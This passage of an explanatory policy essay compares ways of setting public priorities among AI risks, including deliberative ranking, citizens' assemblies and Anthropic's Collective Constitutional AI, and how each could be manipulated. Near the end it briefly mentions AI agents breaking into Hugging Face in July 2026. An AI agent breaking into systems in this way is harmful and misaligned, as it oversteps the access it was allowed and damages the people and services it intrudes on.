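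A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the risks are. The top risk could be ten times as worrying as the second or barely ahead of it, so a ranking can't replace the concern scores in the formula above. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security reached a consensus on which cross-border threats stood out from the rest. In 2016, the department asked the research organisation RAND to identify the greatest risks to homeland security and help it set priorities (RAND, 2018). RAND based its framework partly on research into deliberative ranking. A department with a large budget therefore took the approach seriously, though this doesn't show that it changed how it spent its money as a result.

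Most of the work is in writing the sheets. For the 2012 study, the researchers reviewed more than 400 reports and articles to describe ten threats. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *2000 Progress Report*, call writing the sheets "very labor intensive". They also argue that decision-makers need to know where participants agreed and disagreed, as well as the final order. For example, the terrorist nuclear explosion had an average rank in the middle of the list, and a minister who saw only that rank would not know how deeply participants had disagreed about it.

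### Citizens' assemblies

The organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose its members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from specialists and discuss the evidence. They can then recommend what to do, as well as say which risks worry them.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI companies and governments to give more power to processes of this kind. It describes several levels of power, using rules on how AI systems may persuade people as an example. At the lowest level of involvement, citizens make recommendations and the company interprets them as it likes. At the next, citizens write the rules, which take effect unless the company uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto them. At the level above that, the company can't veto the rules. Beyond that, certain events automatically start a new process and, higher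 still, citizens help decide when and how such processes happen.

The second level would suit decisions about which AI risks get priority. A regulator could ask an assembly to divide ten inspectors among the six risks, so that members would have to give some risks less in order to give others more. The regulator would then follow their division unless it published reasons for changing it. If the assembly assigned four inspectors to job loss and the regulator thought inspectors could do little about it, the regulator could explain why and ask the members to reconsider.

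Anthropic's 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI gives some idea of how much of the public's advice reaches a product. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles for an AI model to follow and voted on them online, without the long discussions of a real assembly. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and used them to train a research model. According to Ovadya and colleagues, it also used one of the principles to train a model that it released. That principle asked the model to be accommodating towards people with disabilities.

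The public's principles shaped an experiment, and one of them reached a product because Anthropic chose to use it. This is the lowest level of power, in which the company interprets the public's advice. As in OpenAI's surveys, participants had a say in how a model should behave but not in which risks should get money or staff. The case is weak evidence about assemblies, because people who had met and questioned specialists might have produced advice that was harder to ignore.

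Ovadya and colleagues admit that giving an assembly more power isn't always better. A binding decision could do harm if the members are badly informed or unrepresentative. Choosing members by lottery also leaves the result partly to chance. If an assembly of 100 people voted 55 to 45 to put misuse ahead of job loss, a different draw could have reversed the result. Organisers could run two assemblies and treat a priority as firm only if both chose it, although that would roughly double the cost.

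### Cost, speed and manipulation

The ratings in this table are rough, since nobody has tried all four methods on the same set of AI risks.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Easiest way to manipulate it | Fit with fast-changing AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights on expert estimates | High for new surveys, lower afterwards | Slow at first, then quick | Choose favourable wording or experts | Good if the weights stay stable and experts can estimate the harm |
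| Treasury scale | Low | Weeks, or days with experts' guesses | Score the evidence to suit a decision | Good for a first look at a new risk |
| Deliberative ranking | Moderate to high | Months for the sheets, a day for each group | Slant the sheets | Poor unless someone keeps updating the sheets |
| Citizens' assembly | High | Usually months | Choose the question or the witnesses | Better for lasting questions than for emergencies |

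Campaigns can sway any method that takes concern straight from polls. In the earlier example with k at 1, X leads Y by 120 to 114. A campaign that raised concern about Y from 0.9 to 1.0 would produce a tie without changing how much harm anyone could prevent.

Campaigners find it harder to influence small groups chosen by lottery, because they can't know in advance whom to persuade. They could still pressure the few people who write the summary sheets or choose the witnesses. An AI company might want the sheet on job loss to emphasise new jobs, and a union might want it to emphasise layoffs. Organisers could let both comment on a draft, then publish the comments with the final version.

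AI risks can change too fast for a long process to keep up. A sheet on loss of control finished in June 2026 would have been out of date in July, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The 2012 groups ranked cyberattacks at or near the bottom, but people who read a current sheet might well rank them higher.

Even an imperfect separation of facts from values would help here. Evidence about AI changes from month to month, but people's views on how bad it is to lose a job or be deceived probably change more slowly. A government could ask the public for weights every few years and experts for new estimates every few months. After an event like the break-in, it would update the probability of further incidents at once and use the Treasury scale to find out whether people had become more frightened or less trusting. It would need to review the weights if people's circumstances changed a lot, for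 example if many bookkeepers lost their jobs and couldn't find others.

Deliberation can also delay decisions. The National Academies warn that some people ask for more analysis or discussion to put off a decision they expect to dislike, although others ask because officials left them out the first time. A developer that expects strict rules could gain a year of sales by calling for another assembly. A regulator could limit such delays by including the affected groups from the start and setting temporary rules that apply until the assembly reports.
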